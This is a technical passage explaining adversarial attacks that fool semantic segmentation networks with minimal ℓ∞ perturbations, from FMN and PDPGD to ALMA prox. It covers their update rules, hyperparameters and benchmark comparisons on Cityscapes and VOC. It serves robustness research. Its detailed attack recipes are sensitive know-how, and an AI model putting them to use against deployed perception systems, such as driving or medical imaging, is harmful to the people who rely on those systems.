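$$\frac{0.03}{1 + 0.5 + 0.5} = 0.015$$

DeepFool's ℓ∞ step moves all three values by exactly this amount. In a segmentation network, each Cityscapes pixel has 18 boundaries between its correct class and the others, and the perturbed image has to be on the wrong side of at least one of them at 99% of the pixels. There is therefore no single boundary to project onto, and projecting onto the nearest boundary for one pixel may undo progress at another.

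The computation required is also prohibitive. Rony notes that, for a classifier, FAB needs one backward pass per class in every iteration, and that on datasets with many classes it keeps only the most likely ones, typically ten. Computing a separate gradient for every boundary in a full-size Cityscapes image would take about 38 million backward passes per iteration. Averaging the margins over the image would reduce this to one pass, but the point where the average reaches zero is not the point where 99% of the labels are wrong. Rony and colleagues therefore left both attacks out of their comparison.

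### Fast minimum-norm attack

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, kept the projected gradient step of PGD but let the allowed size change during the run. Their attack, FMN, alternates between updating the radius $\varepsilon$ and updating the perturbation $\delta$. The radius update has three cases:

- If the attack has not yet succeeded, FMN uses the formula from the previous example to estimate the remaining distance to the boundary, and sets $\varepsilon$ to the current norm plus that distance.
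- If the current image fools the network, FMN multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $1-\gamma$, or sets it to the smallest successful norm so far if that is lower.
- If an earlier image fooled the network but the current one does not, FMN multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $1+\gamma$.

It then takes a gradient step to lower the margin and clips every entry of $\delta$ to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The image moves back and forth across the boundary while $\gamma$ and the step size shrink, and FMN keeps the smallest successful perturbation. With $\gamma = 0.05$, for example, a success at 2/255 reduces the radius to 1.9/255. If the next image fails, the radius grows to 1.995/255. A failure changes the radius only slightly, whereas in the binary search it permanently rules out every smaller budget.

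Clipping also corrects DAG's error in direction. In the three-input example, FMN's first radius is 0.015. If the gradient step is long enough to take all three values past this limit, clipping sets each to 0.015, and the pixel reaches the boundary with the smallest possible norm. A short step would leave the second and third values smaller than the first, as DAG does.

The step length needs to suit the size of the image. FMN scales the gradient to an ℓ2 norm of 1, then multiplies it by the step length, which Rony and colleagues set to 10. If all 6.3 million gradient entries for a Cityscapes image were equally large, one step would change each colour value by about 1/255. The same step would change each value in a small image much more. Pintor and colleagues tried step lengths of 10, 100 and 1,000 for the ℓ∞ norm because the scaled gradient changes individual values so little.

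On classifiers, FMN rarely needed more than 100 steps. At a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 0.0004 (0.1/255), it fooled one ImageNet network on 55.2% of images, against 51.0% for PGD, and tied with PGD on another. But Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that it only rivals other attacks under the ℓ∞ norm, particularly on robust networks, where noisy gradients and flat regions can hinder its first steps. *HO-FMN* (2024) tunes the attack's settings automatically and begins with no limit on $\varepsilon$, so the search can explore before the constraint takes effect.

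To use FMN on segmentation networks, Rony and colleagues averaged its loss over the labelled pixels and counted an image as fooled when APSR reached 99%. FMN's loss is the plain margin, which keeps falling after a pixel's label has changed, so the attack can lower the average by pushing misclassified pixels further from their correct labels even while 2% of the pixels stay correct. The radius depends on a single yes-or-no result for the whole image, and FMN cannot give extra weight to the pixels that caused a failure. This may be why FMN finds small perturbations for many images but fails outright on others.

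### Primal-dual proximal gradient descent

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, went back to the weighted sum of the Carlini–Wagner attack but adjusted the weights during the run. They describe the attack as a game between two players. One player changes the perturbation to minimise

$$\lambda_1\|\delta\| + \lambda_2\,L(x+\delta, y)$$

where $L$ is a smooth loss that decreases as the margin does. The other player sets the two weights, which must add up to 1. It raises $\lambda_2$ while the label is still correct and lowers it once the label is wrong. A single run of 500 iterations thus replaces the repeated optimisations that the Carlini–Wagner attack needs.

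PDPGD also has a better way to reduce the ℓ∞ norm. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies the proximity operator of the norm. This operator replaces a perturbation $v$ with the $u$ that minimises

$$\lambda\|u\|_\infty + \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - v\|_2^2$$

and so trades a smaller norm against staying close to $v$. For the ℓ∞ norm, it lowers the largest entries to a common level, and the total amount it removes is $\lambda$ (as long as some perturbation remains).

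For a perturbation whose entries have absolute values 0.020, 0.010 and 0.010, the proximal operator with $\lambda = 0.004$ reduces only the first entry, to 0.016. With $\lambda = 0.013$, it reduces the first entry by 0.010 to match the others, then takes the remaining 0.003 equally from all three, leaving each at 0.009. Because entries of equal size shrink together, this avoids the oscillation that Carlini and Wagner saw. It is also faster for convex problems, where the guaranteed error after $T$ iterations shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for gradient steps on the norm itself.

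Of the adapted attacks, PDPGD comes closest to a method for many conditions, because it can give each pixel its own weight. Rony and colleagues did this by setting

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\lambda_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{\lambda_j}}, \qquad w_{\text{norm}} = 1 - \sum_i w_i$$

where the sums run over labelled pixels and $\lambda_i$ is now the adjustable value for pixel $i$. All the weights still have to add up to 1. At the start, the norm has a weight of one half and the pixels share the other half, so in a fully labelled Cityscapes image each pixel gets about one four-millionth.

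Because the weights must sum to 1, changing one changes all the others. For example, if three pixels have $e^{\lambda_i}$ equal to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, their weights are 0.125, 0.125 and 0.25, and the norm's weight is 0.5. An attack might drop the third pixel if it only needs to succeed at 99% of pixels. The norm's weight then jumps to 0.67 and the other two pixels' weights rise by a third, although nothing has changed at those pixels. If the third pixel comes back in the next iteration, the weights jump back.

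Rony and colleagues found that weights did oscillate in this way when they let the attack ignore its hardest pixels. PDPGD worked best when it ignored only the unlabelled pixels, so in their comparison it also had to attack the hardest 1%. The fixed sum can also weaken control over the perturbation's size, because if many pixels remain correctly classified, their weights rise together and the norm's weight shrinks towards zero.

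PDPGD's other weakness is in how it combines its two steps. It uses a proximal version of Adam, a common optimiser that divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size. This gives every colour value its own step size. The proximity operator should use the same scaling, but according to Rony and colleagues, PDPGD's operator does not.

For example, the function $|u| + \frac{1}{2}(u-3)^2$ has its minimum at $u = 2$. If the algorithm uses a gradient step of 0.1 on the second term and a proximal step of 0.2 on the first, it can settle at $u = 1$ instead. There, the gradient step raises $u$ to 1.2, and the proximal step, which moves $u$ towards zero by 0.2, brings it back to 1. The mismatch between the step sizes in effect doubles the weight of $|u|$. With millions of colour values, each with its own ratio between the two steps, the algorithm may settle on the solution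 to a different problem. Rony and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the problem is convex, and that convergence would be hard to analyse when it isn't. They did not measure how much of PDPGD's excess norm comes from the mismatch, since their tests of its design varied only which pixels it ignored.

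## ALMA prox step by step

Rony and colleagues designed ALMA prox for segmentation. It gives each pixel its own weight and updates that weight without rescaling the others. It reduces the ℓ∞ norm and keeps the colour values valid in a single step. The name combines ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks), an earlier attack on classifiers by Rony, Granger and colleagues, with "prox", for the proximity operator, which PDPGD also uses.

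At every iteration, the attack tries to lower the sum

$$\underbrace{\|\delta\|_\infty + \iota_\Lambda(\delta)}_{h_1} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i m_i\, P(d_i, \rho_i, \mu_i)}_{h_2}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the set of perturbations that keep every colour value between 0 and 1. The function $\iota_\Lambda$ is 0 inside this set and infinite outside it, so $h_1$ combines the norm with this constraint. In $h_2$, $d_i$ is DLR⁺ at pixel $i$, which is negative when the pixel is misclassified. The mask $m_i$ is 1 at labelled pixels, and $P$ is a penalty whose steepness depends on a multiplier $\mu_i$ and a penalty parameter $\rho_i$, which the attack keeps for each pixel.

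ALMA prox takes a gradient step on the penalties $h_2$, which have a gradient but depend on the network and are not convex. It then applies a proximity operator for the norm $h_1$, which is a simple function but has no usable gradient because it depends only on the largest entry.

### How an augmented Lagrangian finds its weights

A penalty method such as the Carlini–Wagner attack needs a weight for the unmet condition before it runs, and must restart with a new weight if the first was wrong. An augmented Lagrangian method estimates the weight as it runs. It minimises the objective plus a penalty $P(y, \rho, \mu)$, where $y$ is the value of the condition and should end up at or below zero. It then replaces $\mu$, the current estimate of the weight, with the slope of $P$ at the resulting $y$, and repeats.

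Consider minimising $u^2/2$ subject to $u \ge 1$, written as $y = 1 - u \le 0$. The solution is $u = 1$. With ALMA's penalty (given below), $\mu = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$, the minimum is at $u = 0.76$, which violates the constraint. The penalty's slope there is also 0.76, since it has to balance the slope of $u^2/2$. Setting $\mu$ to this slope moves the minimum to 0.91, and the next update moves it to 0.97. The minimum approaches 1 without any change in $\rho$. If $\mu$ stayed at 0.5, $\rho$ would have to keep growing to bring the minimum close to 1, and very steep penalties are hard to minimise by gradient descent.

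The penalty's slope with respect to $y$ must never be negative and must equal $\mu$ at $y = 0$. As $\rho$ goes to infinity, the slope must tend to infinity where the condition fails and to zero where it holds. Raising $\rho$ therefore makes the penalty act more like a hard constraint.

The textbook method nearly completes a minimisation before each update of $\mu$. Rony, Granger and colleagues found this too slow for attacks that run for a few hundred iterations. They also wanted a fixed number of iterations, which a convergence test would not allow. ALMA therefore takes only one gradient step before each update of $\mu$.

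This shortcut makes $\mu$ unstable. On one image of a handwritten digit, $\mu$ repeatedly jumped to high values, and the perturbation grew each time because the penalty outweighed the norm. ALMA therefore moves $\mu$ only part of the way towards each new slope. This smoothing cut the ℓ2 norm of the final perturbation on that image from 2.13 to 1.71.

ALMA performed well on classifiers for the ℓ2 norm. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, its median norm was 0.38 after 100 iterations, while the Carlini–Wagner attack reached 0.57 after about 7,200. For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, ALMA succeeded on every ImageNet image, but its median was 12.10, compared with 7.58 for FMN, which failed on about 6% of images. ALMA minimises the norm by gradient descent, and Rony, Granger and colleagues did not apply it to the ℓ∞ norm.

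### One penalty per pixel

For segmentation, Rony and colleagues use the penalty

$$P(y,\rho,\mu) = \begin{cases} \mu y + \mu\rho y^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\rho^2 y^3 & \text{if } y \ge 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu y}{1 - \max(1,\rho)\,y} & \text{if } y < 0 \end{cases}$$

and its slope is

$$P'(y,\rho,\mu) = \begin{cases} \mu + 2\mu\rho y + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 y^2 & \text{if } y \ge 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu}{(1 - \max(1,\rho)\,y)^2} & \text{if } y < 0 \end{cases}$$

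The slope exceeds $\mu$ at a pixel that is still correctly labelled and is below $\mu$ at one that the attack has fooled. Each multiplier then moves a fifth of the way towards the slope at its own pixel:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \alpha\,\mu_i + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\mu_i, \qquad \hat\mu_i = P'(d_i, \rho_i, \mu_i), \qquad \alpha = 0.8$$

A final clip keeps $\mu_i$ within fixed limits. The table shows one update for pixels in different states, all starting from $\mu = 1$:

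| State of the pixel | $d$ | $\rho$ | Slope | New $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still correct, early in the attack | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.002 |
| Still correct, after seven doublings of $\rho$ | 0.5 | 1.28 | 2.48 | 1.30 |
| On the boundary | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Fooled | −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

At the start, a resistant pixel's multiplier hardly rises, while a fooled pixel's multiplier drops by 11% in one iteration. The resistant pixels still gain relative weight quickly, because the multipliers of most other pixels are falling.

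The $\max(1,\rho)$ in the penalty allows this fast drop. The 2021 attack uses plain $\rho$ instead. With that penalty and $\rho = 0.01$, the slope at −0.5 would be 0.99 rather than 0.44, and the fooled pixel's multiplier would fall by only 0.2%. The 2021 attack started from $\rho = 1$, where the two versions are identical.

The penalty's form for positive $y$ also matters. A common alternative, known as PHR, has slope $\mu + \rho y$ for positive $y$. With $\mu = 10$, $\rho = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, this slope is 10.5, compared with 20.1 for the penalty above. The amount by which the slope exceeds $\mu$ grows with $\mu$ for the penalty above, but not for PHR, so a multiplier can grow by several orders of magnitude in few iterations. Rony, Granger and colleagues chose the penalty above for this reason, even though PHR had done slightly better in an earlier comparison on general optimisation problems.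 They found that multipliers rose too slowly with PHR, so $\rho$ had to rise instead, and a high $\rho$ makes it easier to fool the network but leaves a larger perturbation.

ALMA prox raises $\rho$ only for pixels that make too little progress. Every $M$ iterations, it doubles $\rho_i$ unless pixel $i$ was misclassified at some point during those iterations or $d_i$ has dropped to at most $\tau$ times its earlier value. With $M = 10$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the values from the 2021 attack, a pixel whose $d$ falls from 0.50 to 0.48 in ten iterations gets a steeper penalty, since 0.48 is above 0.475. A pixel whose $\rho$ doubles every time needs about 70 iterations to go from the first row of the table to the second.

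### Dropping the hardest pixels

Only 99% of the labelled pixels have to be misclassified, so the attack can ignore the other 1%. If it didn't, the multipliers for those pixels would keep rising and enlarge the perturbation.

ALMA prox ranks the labelled pixels by $d_i$ at each iteration and leaves the highest ones out of the sum. The share it keeps falls in a straight line from 100% to $\nu = 99\%$:

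$$\text{share kept at iteration } t = 1 - (1-\nu)\,\frac{t-1}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of iterations. On a fully labelled Cityscapes image, the attack ignores no pixels at first, about 10,500 halfway through and about 21,000 at the end. The ranking is new each time, so a pixel can drop out and come back.

The reduced mask $\tilde m$ also affects the multiplier update. An excluded pixel contributes nothing to the sum, so its slope counts as zero and its multiplier falls by a fifth at each iteration. After ten iterations outside the mask, about 11% of the multiplier remains, so a pixel that then returns to the mask starts with a low weight.

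### Scaling all the conditions together

Besides the individual multipliers, ALMA prox has one factor $w$ that multiplies every $d_i$ before it enters the penalty. It starts at 1 and changes at each iteration according to whether the attack is currently succeeding:

$$w \leftarrow w \times \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{1-\gamma_w} & \text{if fewer than 99\% of labelled pixels are wrong} \\[8pt] \dfrac{1}{1+\gamma_w} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

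with $\gamma_w = 0.02$ and $w$ restricted to between 0.1 and 1. Since 1 is also the upper limit, $w$ cannot move until the first success. It then falls by about 2% per iteration for as long as the attack keeps succeeding, and would need 117 successes in a row to reach 0.1.

With the mask and the scale included, the slope that feeds the multiplier update becomes

$$\hat\mu_i = \tilde m_i\, w\, P'(w\,d_i, \rho_i, \mu_i)$$

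The extra factor $w$ comes from the chain rule. At $w = 0.5$, a pixel with $d = 0.5$, $\mu = 1$ and $\rho = 0.01$ has a slope of 0.50, so its multiplier falls even though the pixel is still correctly labelled. A run of successes weakens all the penalties, and the norm can shrink until the attack fails again. Then $w$ rises and the penalties strengthen again.

Dividing by $1 \pm \gamma_w$ slightly favours fooling the network, because one failure followed by one success multiplies $w$ by $1/(1-0.02^2)$, or about 1.0004. Multiplying by $1 \pm \gamma_w$ would give 0.9996, so the penalties would slowly weaken if the attack alternated between success and failure. Rony and colleagues note that such scaling is standard when there are many conditions. They adjust the scale during the run because, they say, there is no principled way to choose it.

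### Reducing the norm within the valid range

Forward-backward splitting is a method for minimising the sum of a smooth function and a convex one that may have kinks. In its basic form, one iteration is

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{prox}_{\lambda h_1}\!\left(\delta^{(t)} - \lambda \nabla h_2(\delta^{(t)})\right)$$

The forward step, inside the brackets, is ordinary gradient descent on the penalties and ignores the norm. The backward step then applies the proximity operator of $h_1$ to the result. (The names have nothing to do with forward and backward passes through a network.) If $v$ is the perturbation after the forward step, the operator returns the valid perturbation $p$ that minimises

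$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|p - v\|_2^2 + \lambda\|p\|_\infty$$

The step size $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Without the validity condition, the operator lowers the largest entries of $v$ to a common level, as in PDPGD. Doing this and then clipping to the valid range does not give the right answer in general, and neither does clipping first. An example is an image with three colour values, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, where $v = (0.5, 0.3, -0.1)$ and $\lambda = 0.3$. The first value can rise by at most 0.1 before it reaches 1.

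| Procedure | Result | Distance term | Norm term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink, then clip | (0.1, 0.25, −0.1) | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.156 |
| Clip, then shrink | (0.067, 0.067, −0.067) | 0.122 | 0.020 | 0.142 |
| Joint minimisation | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.130 |

Shrinking before clipping stops at a level of 0.25, because the calculation includes the added distance from lowering both large entries. But the first entry has to fall to 0.1 anyway, so a lower level adds distance only for the second entry, and going down to 0.1 is worthwhile. Clipping before shrinking can shrink the entries too far, because the shrinking step measures the first entry's distance from 0.1 and leaves out the 0.4 it has already moved from its forward-step value.

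Solving the joint problem directly would mean choosing 6.3 million numbers at once for a Cityscapes image. Rony and colleagues reduce it to one unknown, the norm $\beta$ of the result. Once $\beta$ is fixed, the best $p$ is easy to find: clip each entry of $v$ to its valid range, then to between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. Call the result $p_\beta$. What remains is to minimise

$$\varphi(\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|p_\beta - v\|_2^2 + \lambda\beta, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1$$

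In the example, $p_\beta$ is $(0.1, \beta, -0.1)$ for any $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.3. As $\beta$ falls from 0.3 to 0.1, $\varphi$ falls from 0.170 to 0.130. Below 0.1, all three entries have to shrink, which adds more to $\varphi$ than the smaller norm removes, so $\varphi$ rises again.

Rony and colleagues' Proposition 1 establishes that this search is safe. It states that $\varphi$ is convex and has exactly one minimiser $\beta^\star$, and that

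$$0 \le \beta^\star \le \|v_\Lambda\|_\infty$$

where $v_\Lambda$ is $v$ after clipping to the valid range. The proof has three steps:

1. The joint problem, with both $p$ and $\beta$ as unknowns, is convex: its objective is convex and its conditions are linear inequalities. Minimising a jointly convex function over some of its variables leaves a convex function of the rest, so $\varphi$ is convex.
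2. The squared distance makes the best $p$ unique. Since $\beta^\star$ is the norm of that $p$, it is unique as well.
3. For the upper bound, compare the best $p$ with $v_\Lambda$. The total for the best $p$ cannot be higher. But $v_\Lambda$ is the closest valid point to $v$, so its distance term is at least as low. The norm of the best $p$ therefore cannot exceed the norm of $v_\Lambda$.

A convex function with a single minimum suits ternary search. The search starts with the interval from 0 to $\|v_\Lambda\|_\infty$ and evaluates $\varphi$ one third and two thirds of the way along. If $\varphi$ is smaller at the lower point, the search discards the top third, which cannot contain the minimum. Otherwise it discards the bottom third. In the example, the interval runs from 0 to 0.3, so the search first compares $\varphi(0.1) = 0.130$ with $\varphi(0.2) = 0.145$ and discards everything above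 0.2. It then compares $\varphi(0.067) = 0.142$ with $\varphi(0.133) = 0.134$ and discards everything below 0.067.

Each step leaves two thirds of the interval, so reaching a precision of $\Delta\beta$ takes

$$\left\lceil \frac{\log(\Delta\beta / \|v_\Lambda\|_\infty)}{\log(2/3)} \right\rceil$$

steps. Rony and colleagues use $\Delta\beta = 10^{-5}$, about 0.003/255. That takes at most 29 steps, when the clipped perturbation has a norm of 1, and only 15 when its norm is 1/255. A step consists of clipping and adding up arrays and needs no pass through the network.

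$\varphi$ uses the distance from $p_\beta$ to the original $v$. Using $v_\Lambda$ instead is an easy mistake to make in code, and it would give the "clip, then shrink" answer.

Rony and colleagues compared the ternary search with three general-purpose iterative solvers: dual forward-backward splitting, an accelerated version of it, and Douglas–Rachford splitting. They drew random images and perturbations with 262,144 entries each, varied the typical size of the perturbation from 0.5/255 to 1, and repeated each setting 100 times. All solvers had to reach a precision of $10^{-5}$. The ternary search was generally faster and found better solutions. The accelerated solver was sometimes faster, but in those cases its solutions were worse on average. The objectives differed by only a few per cent, so the main gain is probably in time. The comparison didn't use perturbations from real attacks, but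 the operator also added little to the running time of full attacks.

### A step size for every colour value

Plain forward-backward splitting can converge slowly, because one step size has to suit colour values with very different gradients. ALMA prox gives each colour value $j$ its own scale $s_j$, based on a running average of its squared gradient $g_j$:

$$v_j^{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \alpha\, v_j^{\text{avg}} + (1-\alpha)\,g_j^2, \qquad s_j = \sqrt{\frac{v_j^{\text{avg}}}{1-\alpha^t}} + \epsilon$$

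The average starts at zero, and dividing by $1-\alpha^t$ corrects for this in the early iterations. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The forward step then moves colour value $j$ by $-\lambda g_j / s_j$.

This is Adam's step without momentum. At the first iteration $s_j$ is almost exactly $|g_j|$, so every colour value with a nonzero gradient moves by $\lambda = 0.001$, or about 0.26/255, in the direction that lowers the penalties. The first forward step is therefore an FGSM step. It also avoids DAG's error of direction, since values with small gradients move as far as those with large ones.

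The backward step has to use the same scales. In place of the plain squared distance, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j s_j (p_j - v_j)^2 + \lambda\|p\|_\infty$$

over valid $p$. Mathematicians describe this as measuring distance in a different metric, and because each colour value has a separate weight, the metric is a diagonal matrix. A full matrix could also account for how colour values interact, but it would have 6.3 million rows and columns, and the attack would have to invert it.

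With a diagonal metric, the search for $\beta$ barely changes. The valid range limits each colour value separately, so the closest valid point is the same whatever the weights. Proposition 1 still holds, and the code only needs the weights $s_j$ in the distance term. In the three-value example, giving the second entry a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1 changes the answer from $(0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$ to $(0.1, 0.24, -0.1)$, because the distance term now penalises moving the second entry away from 0.3 more heavily.

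Using the same scales in the gradient and proximal steps avoids PDPGD's mismatch. In the earlier example of $|u| + \frac{1}{2}(u-3)^2$, with a step size of 0.1 for both terms, the gradient step raises $u$ from 2 to 2.1, and the proximal step returns it to 2.

The scales also determine how strongly the norm shrinks. Ignoring the valid range, the level $\beta$ satisfies

$$\sum_{j:\,|v_j| > \beta} s_j\,(|v_j| - \beta) = \lambda$$

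If every penalty gradient halves, the scales soon halve too, so the forward step keeps its length but the backward step removes twice as much in total. The perturbation therefore shrinks faster when the multipliers and $w$ decrease after a run of successes, even though $\lambda$ has not grown.

### The complete loop

ALMA prox starts from $\delta = 0$ and repeats the following steps 500 times:

1. Run the network on $x + \delta$ and compute $d_i$ at every labelled pixel. If at least 99% of these pixels are wrong and the norm is the smallest so far, save the perturbation.
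2. Raise or lower $w$ according to whether the 99% threshold was met.
3. Rank the labelled pixels by $d_i$ and build the reduced mask $\tilde m$.
4. Update the multipliers $\mu_i$.
5. At every tenth iteration, double $\rho_i$ at the pixels that have made no progress.
6. Add up the penalties with the new values and compute the gradient of the sum with respect to $\delta$.
7. Update the scales $s_j$ and take the forward step.
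8. Find $\beta$ by ternary search and clip the perturbation to get the new $\delta$.

Only steps 1 and 6 involve the network, so each iteration requires one forward and one backward pass. Step 4 also uses a derivative, but only of the penalty formula.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Iterations $N$ | 500 |
| Success threshold $\nu$ | 99% |
| Step size $\lambda$ | 0.001 falling to 0.0001 |
| Smoothing $\alpha$, for multipliers and scales | 0.8 |
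| Initial multiplier $\mu$ | 1 at every pixel |
| Initial penalty parameter $\rho$ | 0.01 at every pixel |
| Growth factor of $\rho$ | 2 |
| Adjustment rate of $w$ | 0.02 |
| Range of $w$ | 0.1 to 1 |
| Iterations between checks $M$ | 10 (from the 2021 attack) |
| Improvement threshold $\tau$ | 0.95 (from the 2021 attack) |
| Range of $\mu$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{12}$ (from the 2021 attack) |

Rony and colleagues do not restate the last three settings for segmentation. A single multiplier $\mu$ at its lower limit of $10^{-6}$ is negligible, but two million of them add up to about 2, while the norm has a weight of 1. A limit that is harmless for a classifier could therefore keep the penalties from becoming weak enough on a large image.

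The smoothing is lighter than in the 2021 attack, which used 0.9 for 1,000 iterations, because the multipliers have less time to adjust with fewer iterations. Rony and colleagues give only the starting and final values of the step size. The 2021 attack kept its step size constant until it first fooled the network, then reduced it exponentially.

The pseudocode in Rony's thesis needs two corrections. When it adjusts $w$, it compares the share of wrong pixels with $\tau$, but the equation in the main text uses $\nu$. With $\tau = 0.95$, the penalties would start to weaken once 95% of pixels were wrong, before the attack had succeeded. The error in the test for $\rho$ is more serious. Read literally, the test keeps $\rho_i$ unchanged only at a check that the pixel passes, and doubles it at every iteration between checks. Starting from 0.01, $\rho$ would take about 150 iterations to exceed the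 largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold. The rule in the 2021 paper, which changes $\rho$ only at the checks, is clearly the intended one.

For a targeted attack, $d_i$ has to be negative exactly when the target class $t$ has the highest logit. For classifiers, Rony, Granger and colleagues use

$$\frac{\max_{k \ne t} z_k - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

where $z_{\pi_4}$ is the fourth-largest logit. The rest of the loop stays the same, with the target map in place of the true labels.

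*Adversarial Library*, a collection of attack implementations for PyTorch, added ALMA prox, DAG and PDPGD in version 0.2.0 (2023), so a user can run all three on the same network with the same inputs. Its segmentation attacks take a network that returns logits, images scaled to between 0 and 1, a label map, a mask of the pixels to attack and a switch for targeted attacks. The success threshold defaults to 0.99.

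### How much the mask helps, and what theory guarantees

Rony and colleagues tested the mask separately by running untargeted ALMA prox and PDPGD attacks on DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using Cityscapes images. They ran each attack with three masks. The first excluded only the unlabelled pixels, the second also excluded the hardest 1% from the start, and the third gradually raised the excluded share from 0 to 1%.

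Using a mask to exclude hard pixels made ALMA prox's perturbations slightly smaller. Excluding the pixels gradually had no visible benefit over excluding them immediately, as the two versions produced overlapping curves. The mask's effect could be larger on other networks or in targeted attacks, which the test did not cover. Rony and colleagues did not test the scaling factor, the modified penalty or the diagonal metric in this way, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

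PDPGD did best when it excluded only the unlabelled pixels, because its weights, which must add up to 1, oscillate when pixels drop out and return. ALMA prox does not fix the total weight, so when a pixel leaves the mask and its multiplier decays, the other multipliers keep their values. The multipliers still affect one another indirectly, through the perturbation and $w$.

Forward-backward splitting is guaranteed to reach the global minimum of convex problems, but the penalties of a neural network are not convex. For nonconvex problems, the known guarantees are only local. Under suitable conditions, the method converges to a point that small changes cannot improve, but a much smaller perturbation may exist elsewhere. Proposition 1 therefore guarantees that each backward step is solved optimally, but not that the attack finds the smallest perturbation.

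Even the local guarantees do not apply directly to ALMA prox. They require a fixed objective, whereas ALMA prox changes its mask, multipliers, penalty parameters and scale during the run. DLR⁺ also has kinks where two logits swap ranks, so $h_2$ is not smooth everywhere. The method does not measure how far the norm of the saved perturbation is from the true minimum.

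## How far the solvers' answers differ

Rony and colleagues ran eleven attacks on the same trained networks and the same images, so any difference between two attacks on one network comes from how they search for perturbations. On one Cityscapes network, the median perturbation size was 0.24/255 for ALMA prox and 6.30/255 for DAG, about 26 times as large.

### Networks, images and budgets

The benchmark uses the validation images of VOC and Cityscapes and seven ordinarily trained networks. Five are convolutional: a DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50 and an FCN HRNetV2 W48 for each dataset, and a deeper DeepLabV3+ for VOC. The other two, both for Cityscapes, are a small and a larger SegFormer, a transformer-based network. Rony and colleagues also attacked one adversarially trained network on each dataset.

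DAG, FMN, PDPGD and ALMA prox each had a limit of 500 iterations per image. The binary searches used 520 gradients with PGD and 260 with iterative FGSM.

Segmentation tests often resize an image before the network processes it, then resize the label map back. Rony and colleagues left out this pair of steps, so the attack changed exactly the colour values that the network received. Leaving them out changed clean mIoU by at most 0.8 points. They attacked the ordinary Cityscapes networks at the full 2048 × 1024 pixels, and scaled VOC images so that the shorter side had 512 pixels.

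The table gives the median and mean norms for DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50, multiplied by 255. A failed search counts as 255. The PGD rows are for single 40-step runs at each trial budget.

| Attack | Cityscapes, untargeted | Cityscapes, targeted | VOC, untargeted | VOC, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 255 / 236.77 | 3.49 / 3.71 | 80.10 / 120.93 | 0.37 / 0.43 |
| PGD, DLR | 17.75 / 24.23 | 8.37 / 67.86 | 7.22 / 26.42 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
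| DAG, step 0.003 | 6.30 / 7.51 | 11.34 / 12.96 | 5.69 / 6.63 | 4.21 / 4.50 |
| FMN | 1.97 / 96.57 | 255 / 254.36 | 0.46 / 38.34 | 0.42 / 0.45 |
| PDPGD | 1.06 / 2.82 | 14.51 / 14.41 | 0.73 / 1.77 | 0.28 / 0.36 |
| ALMA prox | 0.24 / 0.26 | 1.15 / 1.17 | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.25 / 0.26 |

ALMA prox had the lowest median and mean perturbation sizes on all seven ordinary networks, for both goals. In the untargeted Cityscapes attacks, its median was between 0.24 and 0.40, PDPGD's was three to four times as large, and DAG's was more than 20 times as large.

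### Failures and oversized perturbations

In the untargeted Cityscapes attack, FMN found perturbations below 2/255 for about half of the images but failed on about 35%. These failures account for most of the gap between its median of 1.97 and its mean of 96.57.

ALMA prox succeeded on all 500 images, since a single failure would have added 255/500 = 0.51 to its mean, which was only 0.26. Its largest perturbation on this network was below 0.55/255, while DAG needed 8/255 to fool about three quarters of the images.

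In the targeted attack on Cityscapes, PDPGD's mean perturbation size, 14.41, is slightly below its median, so it can have failed on few images, if any. But its perturbations were more than ten times as large as those of ALMA prox.

Which settings look better can also depend on whether we compare medians or means. On the larger SegFormer, reducing DAG's step from 0.003 to 0.001 lowered the untargeted median by 3%, from 8.83 to 8.59, but raised the mean from 9.02 to 53.65. If the successful perturbations were close to the median, the attack with the smaller step must have failed on about 18% of the images, making it much less reliable.

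### Why the ranking changes with the goal

PGD with cross-entropy failed on more than half of the images in the untargeted Cityscapes attack, yet in the targeted attack only ALMA prox had a lower median perturbation size. PDPGD dropped from second place in the untargeted attack to behind DAG in the targeted one.

The cross-entropy loss probably explains most of PGD's change. At each pixel, the gradient of the loss with respect to the labelled class's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives that class. In an untargeted attack, $p$ is the correct class's probability. A pixel that is still classified correctly with $p = 0.9$ has a gradient of size 0.1, while one that the attack has already fooled, with $p = 0.01$, has a gradient of size 0.99. The fooled pixels therefore dominate the update, which is why *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic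 Segmentation Models* calls the loss unsuitable for untargeted attacks on segmentation. In a targeted attack, $p$ is the target class's probability. It rises towards 1 as the attack succeeds at a pixel, so that pixel loses its influence on the update.

The results with the DLR loss fit this explanation. In the untargeted attack, PGD had a lower median with DLR than with cross-entropy on six of the seven ordinary networks, but in the targeted attack its median was higher with DLR on all seven.

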